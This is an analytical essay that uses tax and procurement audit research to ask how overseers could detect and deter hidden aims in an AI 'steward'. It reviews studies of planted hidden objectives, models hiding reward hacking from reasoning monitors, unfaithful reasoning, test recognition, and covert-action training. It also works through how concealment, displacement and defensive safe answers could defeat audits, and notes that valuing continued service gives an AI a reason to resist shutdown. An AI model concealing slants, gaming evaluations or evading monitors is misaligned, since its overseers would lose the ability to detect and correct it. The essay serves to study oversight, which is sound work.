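The random audits also missed much of the unreported income of private businesses. American partnerships and many smaller companies pay no corporate income tax, and their owners report the profits on their own returns. Auditors examined the owners' returns but rarely the businesses' accounts, and found less than 5 percent of this income unreported. When the authority separately audited 4,515 company returns for 2003 and 2004, it found about 20 percent unreported.

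The random audits probably made the richest people look more honest than they were. They found 4 percent of income unreported across the population but only 0.6 percent among the top 0.01 percent. Adding estimates for foreign accounts and private businesses raises the top 1 percent's share of all unreported income from 11 percent to 33 percent in the central case (range 21 to 44 percent).

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter criticised the evasion estimates in a 2021 draft, and Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) replied in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*. The dispute was largely about a standard correction for lax auditors. The most thorough auditors find about three times as much evasion as the average one, so the draft multiplied the evasion auditors found by fixed factors. Auten and Splinter objected that people with a lot of detected evasion had probably had a thorough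 auditor already, so the correction exaggerated evasion at the top. Reck and colleagues replied that the correction also understates evasion by people who had lax auditors, and that nobody knows which error is larger. But when they tried Auten and Splinter's sliding scale of multipliers, estimated evasion by the top 1 percent fell.

The 2025 version spreads the correction across income groups differently and tests several alternatives. Depending on the choice, the estimated share of income that the top 0.1 percent hides varies by about ten percentage points, so the true figure remains very uncertain. But according to Reck and colleagues, Auten and Splinter did not dispute that random audits missed a substantial amount.

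Guyton and colleagues blame the audit procedures of the time, not the random selection. The auditors lacked the information, resources or specialist skills to find well-hidden income, so they had a reasonable chance of catching careless evaders but almost no chance of catching careful ones. Overseers who tested their own audits on clumsy slants might similarly measure a detection power, q, of one half, but q would fall sharply once the steward tried to hide its slants.

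### When concealment is worth buying

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which taxpayers can pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. A $50,000 offshore company is a waste of money for someone hiding $20,000 but cheap for someone hiding $5 million. The rich also face more audits, which makes concealment more valuable to them if it works against those audits.

The data show that rich people hid income where auditors rarely looked. They don't show that frequent audits caused this, because rich people also had more to hide and better advisers. The effect of audit rates on concealment is therefore only a prediction of the model, though a plausible one.

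A steward might find concealment even more worthwhile, because it could learn once how to fool its auditors and then apply the lesson to every decision. Suppose the effort of learning this is equivalent to losing 3,000g, where g is the gain from slanting one decision. Over 10,000 decisions, that is 0.3g each. Suppose also that concealment reduces detection power from one half to one tenth, and that the overseers audit 1 percent of decisions and penalize each slant they find separately.

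| Penalty per slant found | Average profit from an unconcealed slant | Average profit from a concealed slant | What the steward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50g | 0.75g | 0.65g | Slants without concealment |
| 100g | 0.5g | 0.6g | Slants and conceals |
| 200g | 0 | 0.5g | Slants and conceals |
| 400g | −1g | 0.3g | Slants and conceals |
| 800g | −3g | −0.1g | Stays honest |

Doubling the penalty from 50g to 100g doesn't prevent any slants. It only makes the steward hide them, so the overseers find about 10 a year instead of 50 and may think the penalty is working. Because the steward can hide slants, deterring them takes a penalty of at least 700g instead of 200g. More audits also lead only to concealment at first. With a penalty of 200g, the steward starts concealing its slants once the audit probability passes about 0.4 percent, and stops slanting only at 3.5 percent. If concealment worked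 perfectly, no penalty or number of audits would deter the steward.

Malik showed in 1990 that heavy penalties can backfire by encouraging people to hide violations. In *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024) build on this idea to study how an organisation should audit another one that can hide its problems. Volkswagen, for example, developed software that evaded emissions tests instead of investing in better equipment.

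In one model, a supplier discovers a problem at some random moment, and its customer can learn of it only from the supplier or from an audit. The supplier can report the problem or spend effort on hiding it. The customer can penalise a hidden problem, and can also offer to pay part of the repair if the supplier reports it. Under the best policy, the supplier reports at once. The supplier's share of the repair bill starts low and rises over time, but never above what hiding the problem would cost, because beyond that point the supplier would rather hide it. Once the share reaches that limit, the customer waits for a random time and then audits. During this wait, an audit is equally likely on any day, however long the customer has already waited. An audit that finds no problem resets the share to its lowest level. Audits on fixed dates can be better than random ones, but only if hiding is expensive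 and unreliable and the supplier can't afford the repair alone.

The limit on what the supplier pays is a problem for anyone overseeing a capable steward. If the steward can hide a slant with almost no difficulty, the overseers can impose almost no penalty for confessing. Leniency is also better suited to a supplier whose problem arose by accident, because a steward could slant a decision on purpose, confess and keep most of the gain unless the overseers also reversed the decision.

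A steward could move a slant to somewhere the auditors don't look instead of hiding it. This is displacement, a shift of misconduct to places or forms that audits do not reach, as when Olken's village officials gave more jobs to relatives. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models displacement among people who face an automated score, such as loan applicants. In one example, a rejected applicant could qualify by earning a credential, overstating income or overstating assets, at costs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Applicants caught lying end up 2 worse off than those who get away with it, so the risk of detection adds twice its probability to the cost of each lie. If the lender detects 5 percent of lies, overstating assets is the lowest-cost option, at 0.3 in total. If it detects 40 percent, both lies cost at least 1, compared with 0.6 for the credential,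 so the applicant earns the credential.

If the lender raised the detection rate to 40 percent only for lies about assets, the applicant would lie about income instead, at a total cost of 0.4. To make honesty the lowest-cost option, the lender has to detect at least 20 percent of lies about assets and 15 percent of lies about income. A steward might have many more ways to be dishonest, such as misstating reservoir levels, weighing them unfairly or choosing when to consider a request. Its overseers would have to make every dishonest option less attractive than honesty, including any they hadn't thought of.

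Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's work is theoretical, and it assumes that applicants know the odds of detection for each lie. They find that because audits sometimes accuse honest people, the best amount of auditing is the least that deters lying. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, while someone who cares about everyone's welfare prefers mild penalties with a lot of detection.

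### When honest officials play safe

Audits can also change the behaviour of people with nothing to hide. In Chile, public bodies such as hospitals and ministries can buy goods through open auctions or directly from a supplier they choose. The government was promoting auctions, which are more competitive and easier for outsiders to check. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that audits by the national comptroller made public bodies use fewer auctions.

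The comptroller chose whom to audit partly by a secret score that reflected each body's size and importance. Bodies just above a cut-off score were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than bodies just below it but were otherwise similar, so a sudden change in behaviour at the cut-off is probably due to the audits. This method is called regression discontinuity. Just above the cut-off, the share of spending that went through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and the share through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher. Over half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases that officials justified as emergencies, the justification most open to overuse.

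The change probably made purchasing worse. Suppliers that hadn't sold to a body before won fewer of its contracts. Prices rose by 10 to 15 percent for the products the researchers could compare, though these made up at most about 2 percent of spending. The estimates are imprecise, and the move away from auctions was half as large in the second year.

To find the cause, the comptroller ran extra audits of 105 contracts and recorded every check. Auditors ran an average of 51 checks on each auction and 19 on each direct contract. They found about 4.5 infractions per auction and 1.8 per direct contract. Adjusting for the size and type of purchase hardly changed the difference in checks. About 90 percent of that difference arose at the stage when officials choose a supplier, where the two procedures differ most.

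Officials who followed the government's advice and used auctions therefore looked worse in an audit. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, fewer than one in five thought an infraction was very likely to lead to dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties, but two thirds thought a reprimand was very likely. Nearly three quarters rated the overall consequences as at least as bad as a 5 percent pay cut. Corrupt and honest officials would have learned the same lesson from an audit, and the data can't fully separate them, but an honest official who sometimes makes mistakes had enough reason to avoid auctions.

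An honest steward might also practice defensive decision-making, which means choosing the option that is easiest to defend over the one that seems best. Suppose it can divide the water by a simple formula that rests on five checkable claims, or by a fuller assessment of forecasts, crops and soils that gives a better answer but rests on 50. If auditors find fault with 4 percent of claims, they will find at least one fault in 18 percent of decisions that use the formula and 87 percent of those that use the assessment. A steward that lost something whenever auditors found a fault would prefer the formula.

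The steward could also give each region half of the water every season, which few people would call unreasonable. Since the east's best share varies evenly from 40 to 60 percent, this would be wrong by five points on average, half the average error from always giving the east 60 percent. If the overseers averaged the differences between the steward's answers and the experts', they would find no slant, because the differences would cancel out. To detect the problem, they would have to notice that the experts' answers changed from season to season while the steward's did not.

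Penalising only slants, not ordinary mistakes, would give the steward less reason to play safe. But the Chilean officers worried more about their reputations and careers than about formal penalties, so overseers would also need to be careful about how they used a record of minor faults, for example when deciding whether to renew the steward's appointment.

### What overseers could do

Changing audit methods unpredictably would make concealment more expensive. If half of the audits used a second, equally powerful method, and learning to fool it cost the steward another 3,000g, the penalty needed to deter a slant would fall from 700g to 400g. Wang and colleagues give theoretical support for unpredictable timing, but they don't study a mixture of methods. The American tax data offer some indirect support for mixing methods. Ordinary audits, which included specialised programmes for the wealthy,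 reached only 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent each year, but the extra tax they found was at least 1.2 percent of what the whole group owed. The estimate from the random audits, which used one standard procedure, was below 0.05 percent. The difference in methods may explain only part of this gap, because ordinary audits also targeted suspicious returns and the random estimate is imprecise for such a small group.

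The evidence is better for keeping records and examining them again later. Foreign accounts that had escaped random audits came to light within a few years because banks had kept records and the government eventually obtained some of them. Suppose the steward's overseers stored every file and had an even chance of getting, within five years, an automatic test that could find half of all slants, concealed or not. They could run it on every decision, so each slant would have about a 25 percent chance of eventual discovery, and a penalty of 4g would be enough.

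The steward would still need to have something to lose after five years, such as a promised benefit the overseers hadn't yet delivered. The bank records were also useful because the taxpayers hadn't written them. If the steward could edit its own logs, a better test might find nothing in them. Even the American crackdown had limits. The people on the second list disclosed only about 12 percent of the wealth Americans were hiding in tax havens in 2007.

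Some organisations punish concealment more than the original fault. Wang and colleagues report that the jeans company Levi's drops suppliers that try to hide a violation but works with those that admit one. The structure of their best policy stays the same when hiding a problem carries its own penalty, though they don't measure how well such penalties work in practice. A steward's overseers might run an automatic check for doctored logs on all 10,000 files. If the check caught 1 percent of concealed slants, an extra penalty of 50g for concealment, on top of 200g for a slant, would remove the benefit of hiding. But the steward would then have a reason to hide its concealment too, and an honest steward with a gap in its logs might look guilty.

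Overseers could discourage defensive decisions by examining simple and complex decisions equally closely. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking the same number of steps in each procedure, auditing direct contracts more often, or penalising their overuse more heavily, but they did not test these ideas. If the steward's auditors picked five claims at random from every file, the short and long files would each have an 18 percent chance of showing a fault. However, each claim in the long file would have only a one in ten chance of being checked, so auditors would be less likely to catch a given false claim there.

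Gerardino and colleagues also suggest looking more closely at why an official chose the simpler procedure. That would be easier with an AI steward than with a procurement officer. The auditors could take a few seasons in which the steward used its formula, have it do the fuller assessment too, and see how much the answer changed.

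## Can audits find, and discourage, hidden aims in AI systems?

Overseers can examine an AI steward in ways that no auditor can examine an official. They can restore last year's version, ask it the same question a thousand times or inspect its internal calculations. To test whether these methods are enough to expose an aim that nobody gave a system, researchers have trained secret aims into AI models and asked other people, or other AI systems, to find them.

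### Searching for a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known errors in the reward models that score outputs during training, and not to admit doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, all found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

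One model and four teams are too few to give a success rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing the model as behaving that way. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method.

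The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most trials, use one additional tool. After a limited investigation, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
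| Conversations collected by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Replies whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The three best tools all used a second AI model to draft many varied inputs. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat. None of the tools requires access to the audited model's weights, but they all require more control over its input than an ordinary chat window allows.

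Tools that use the model's internals helped less than the 2025 experiment might suggest. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because the successful teams in 2025 also had the training data, which the AI investigator did not. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to benefit from a tool that could produce good evidence, because it rarely called the tool, couldn't tell useful results from noise, or couldn't work out what they implied.

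The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. Using chat alone, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's conversations, the figures were 37 and 41 respectively. Repeating one kind of audit would therefore do little to uncover an aim it tends to miss, so a steward's overseers would do better to use several kinds.

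All 56 models had something to find, so these success rates don't show how often the investigator would flag an honest model. The investigator had to make ten guesses every time. For a steward, those guesses would be more useful as a list of features for auditors to swap in its stored files. With ten features to test, the auditors would need a strict standard of proof to avoid false findings.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports better results from a method that retrains a limited part of the model, which requires access to its weights. The researchers considered 13 AuditBench models and required in advance that each one show its hidden behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven met this condition, and the method revealed the hidden behaviour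 in all seven.

That condition leaves out the faint or inconsistent behaviours that would worry a steward's overseers most, though it makes sense for testing a method. A steward that always gives the east 60 percent might meet it, but one that adds a point or two to the east's share in some seasons probably would not.

### Why an unplanned aim may be harder to find

The way researchers plant an aim in a model can leave clues. The AuditBench models that learned from documents had trained on 40,000 descriptions of their own behaviour, and they confessed more readily than the others, even after training against confession. The best tool exposed more than 80 percent of them. On models that had learned from example conversations, it did only modestly better than chat, and tougher training against confession removed most of that advantage. An accidental aim would probably come from rewards for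 certain conduct, with no document describing it, so the models trained on conversations are likely to be the better guide to how well audits would find one.

A planted aim also comes from a short period of training at the end. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple tools could recover the content of such training from some models' internals. An aim that formed gradually, along with everything else the model learned, might not leave such a concentrated trace. The researchers also confirmed that every AuditBench model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did, a check nobody would have made for an aim that arose by accident.

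However, AuditBench trained its models not to confess. An aim that arose by accident might lack that protection, and a direct question or an unusual prompt could then reveal it.

Overseers could use planted aims to estimate their detection power, q. They could copy the steward, train a small slant into some of the copies, and give all of them to auditors who didn't know which had been altered. The results would show how often the auditors missed a slant and how often they reported one that wasn't there. The estimate of q would probably be too high, for the reasons above, but it would be better than a guess.

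### Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text can leave out what caused the answer, so auditors may not learn from it why the steward chose 60 percent. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested for such omissions by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In these cases the hint was a but-for cause of the answer, as the data centres are of the water steward's choice.

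In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one AI model to monitor a more capable model for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it could see only that model's actions. But when the researchers used the monitor's reports to penalise the more capable model in training, that model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

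If auditors found a slant by reading the steward's reasoning and the overseers then retrained it to avoid such reasoning, the retraining might remove the evidence but not the slant. It would be safer to retrain the steward on findings from other sources, such as the swap test, and use its written reasoning only for detection. These results come from early-2025 models, so newer systems may disclose more or less.

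### Do AI systems respond to the threat of an audit?

A penalty could influence an AI system in two ways. The system might reason about it, as a taxpayer does, and conclude that a slant isn't worth the risk. Or developers might apply penalties during training, which would make the penalised conduct less common even if the system never reasoned about them. Overseers could influence a steward that reasons about penalties by announcing a new audit probability, but they would have to retrain a steward that penalties had shaped only through training.

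In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran a small test related to the first kind of response. Two commercial AI models did 60 office tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a common free slot in several calendars. In half of the 240 runs, the instructions included a warning that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". In the basic set-up, 87 percent of answers were correct with the warning and 90 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second set-up, which sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, checked every answer and allowed one retry, all answers were correct with or without the warning.

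This is weak evidence that AI systems ignore penalties. The warning didn't mention audits, and no actual penalty backed it. Three of the four task types were so easy that the models always got them right, which left little room for improvement. The models also almost never claimed success falsely, so the experiment couldn't show whether an audit would have made them more honest. The second set-up improved the results by providing more resources, at almost five times the cost, so its success doesn't show how models respond to incentives.

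Su also proposes a system in which an assistant earns more authority by passing random checks that it can't predict. The system has been tested only in a simulation. False claims fell from 33 percent with no incentives to 11.5 percent under the full system, but Su programmed the simulated assistant to respond to incentives. Even with that programming, switching off just the checks raised false claims only to 13.7 percent. Su warns that making continued service valuable to an AI system also gives it a reason to avoid being shut down. This warning applies equally to any benefit the overseers might promise a steward.

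### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study the second kind of response. They start from the economics of crime but don't assume that a model thinks about rewards. They say it has an "incentive" only when training makes some conduct more likely. Their setup has a solver, which produces an answer, and an auditor, which decides whether to challenge it.

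Suppose the solver gets an extra reward Ω from misbehaving and loses D if an audit finds the misbehaviour. The auditor earns c for catching it, pays k for each audit and loses f for a false accusation. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when

audit probability = Ω/D, and

share of honest answers = (c − k)/(c + f).

A heavier penalty reduces auditing at this balance point without making the solver more honest, as in the earlier game between the steward and its overseers.

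However, two systems in training may never settle at that point. Each adjusts gradually to the other, and Agarwal and colleagues show that the systems wouldn't naturally return to this balance. Their method therefore adds a controller that keeps trying different sets of rewards and more often uses those that have recently worked best.

In their experiment, the solver wrote computer programs or declined to answer, and the auditor tried to write a test that the program would fail. Both began as copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The controller's objective favored correct programs that the auditor left alone. It ranked any wrong program below no answer, and ranked a wrong program that the auditor missed lowest of all.

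The share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9 percent to 28.6 percent over the training run. It stayed at about 60 percent when the rewards were fixed or the solver was trained alone. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver gave wrong programs for 57 percent, compared with 84 percent for a version trained with a simple fixed reward.

Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. When the solver attempted one of the 400 problems, it was right more often than the other versions, but it attempted so few that it solved fewer overall than the version with the fixed reward. Declining is reasonable when a wrong program does harm and someone else can write the right one. A water steward can't decline, because someone has to divide the river, so the equivalent might be a safe, uninformative answer such as 50 percent every season. The researchers did only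 one training run of each kind.

The experiment doesn't show that rare audits work, either. Tests checked every program for correctness, so training never depended on a small chance of being caught. Each program also clearly passed or failed, whereas the steward could choose any share from 40 to 60 percent and still pass a review for reasonableness.

### Random review of decisions that raise no suspicion

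For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose a procedure much closer to random deep audits, though their coding experiment did not use it. The AI auditor checks every answer from the solver and flags those that seem wrong. A more expensive judge, such as a person, reviews every flagged answer and a random selection of the rest. This selection happens after the answers and flags are final, so neither AI system can adjust to it. If the judge finds a fault in an answer that the auditor didn't flag, both the solver and the auditor lose reward, so the auditor can't do well by flagging nothing.

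Suppose an AI auditor screens the water steward's 10,000 decisions and flags half a percent of the honest ones. If the steward is mostly honest, that is about 50 decisions, and deep audits of those leave the overseers time for 50 random deep audits of the rest. As before, deep audits detect half of all slants and wrongly report a slant in 2 percent of honest decisions. If the AI auditor flags 30 percent of slanted decisions, a penalty of about 7g is enough to deter a single slant, where g is the steward's gain from it. If it flags none of them, the penalty must be about 435g, about twice the 208g needed when all 100 audits are random.

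The random reviews also limit how much the overseers have to trust the AI auditor. If the auditor shared the steward's aim and so flagged nothing, the judge would still see some of the decisions it had passed. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that even with random reviews and a large penalty, an auditor that flagged honest answers more often than dishonest ones could make honesty the worse choice.

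Developers set training penalties as numbers, so unlike penalties that depend on what a steward values, they don't require the steward to own or want anything. But training rewards whatever passes the audits. If auditors recognise half of all slants, training will discourage that half and may leave the other half unchanged, or even make it more common.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) turn this worry into a theorem. They assume that good work has more aspects than any evaluation covers and that a system has limited effort to divide among them. They show that if training makes the system respond to its evaluation at all, the system will put too little effort into the aspects nobody checks. They treat the system "as if" it were maximising something, without claiming that it reasons this way.

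An ordinary review checks whether the steward's figures are accurate and its reasons coherent, but not whether it weighted the figures fairly. Deep audits would also evaluate the weighting, but only for one decision in a hundred and only as well as auditors could judge it. The theorem depends on its assumptions and doesn't establish how much the steward would neglect fair weighting. The neglect may be small if the steward mostly cares about the right things already.

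### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only during tests can pass all of them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave AI models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

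Recognising a test can also change what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, which cut the rate of these actions in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this belief made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and more capable models will probably be better at recognising tests.

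Deep audits avoid part of this problem because they examine the steward's real decisions. When the steward divides the water in June, there is no test to recognise, and the decisions to audit are drawn only later. A steward that wanted to behave well only when audited would therefore have to behave well every time.

The problem returns when auditors restore the steward and give it an altered file, which it may recognise as a test. To check for this, auditors can first have the restored steward decide the original file several more times, since its answers may vary by chance, and compare the results with its real decision. If it gave the east 60 percent in June but averages 53 percent on the same file in the audit, it is behaving differently under audit, and the swap results can't be trusted. The difference would also be strong evidence that something was wrong, provided the auditors had restored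 the right version and the same information.

Overseers could also look for natural swaps in the steward's real decisions. If a data centre moved from the east to the west one year and the steward's shares moved with it, overseers would not need an altered file. Such events are rare, and other things usually change at the same time.

### Can weaker auditors judge a stronger steward?

Auditors can do some parts of their job without being as capable as the steward. To run the data-centre swap, they only have to move the data centres and compare two numbers. Checking a reservoir reading is about as simple, as is finding that the steward calculated 54 percent before it looked for more arguments. Baker and colleagues' monitor was also less capable than the model it watched.

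Auditors can also get help from AI systems that argue against each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. Two AI models that had the text argued for different answers. People chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent of the time without help. A steward's auditors could have one AI system defend the decision and another attack it.

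Debate may work less well for a steward, though. The judges in that experiment did not have the text, but the debaters could quote it to them. A steward's auditors might have every document and still be unable to follow the argument. Each question in the experiment also had a right answer. If the steward says that a pattern across 30 years of soil readings justifies giving the east another four points, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the insight is real or invented, however clearly two AI systems argue about it.

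The number of things to check may also grow faster than the auditors' capacity. Wang and Huang assume that each pair of tools an AI system uses can interact in a way that needs its own check. If every pair interacts, a steward with 10 tools has at least 55 things to check, and one with 20 has at least 210. These counts may overstate the problem, since one test of the final decision can cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system might stop looking for gaps in its evaluation and start weakening the evaluation itself.

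A more capable AI auditor might understand the steward's reasons where people can't, but the most capable one available might be closely related to the steward. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. If two auditors each miss half of all slants, together they miss only a quarter when their mistakes are independent, but still miss half when they have the same blind spots.

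An AI auditor that shared the steward's training might also share its preference for data centres. Overseers could reduce this risk by using models from different developers and testing each one on files with planted slants. They could also have the AI auditor propose tests and let people judge the results. If it suspected a bias toward data centres, for example, it would propose the swap, and anyone could read the result. This works only when a suspicion leads to a simple test. If the steward and every capable auditor agreed on an argument that no person could follow, the overseers would have to accept or reject it without knowing whether it was right.

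### What the highest assurance levels would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside auditors should examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor can see and how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | Access to AI systems | What it could still miss |
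|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions, plus limited private information | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs | Long-running concealment, undisclosed systems |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
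| AAL-4 | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

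At AAL-4, several independently selected teams would have full access to the company and could make unannounced inspections. Records would show any tampering, and auditors would verify the computer hardware, destroying samples to look for hidden changes. Whistleblowers could earn bounties, and other specialists would try to defeat the checking system.

These measures mainly address deception by the company. For example, they should reveal a secret training run or a public model that differs from the one auditors examined. A steward's overseers would need the same guarantees, because a deep audit is worthless if someone has restored the wrong version or edited the logs. But authentic logs can still contain misleading reasons. AAL-3 includes extensive research into the models' internals, yet Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the remaining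 uncertainties. A company could therefore be honest with its auditors and still supply a steward that has an aim nobody had noticed.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. If the same model ran ten rivers, much of that work could serve all ten, but each would still need its own deep audits.
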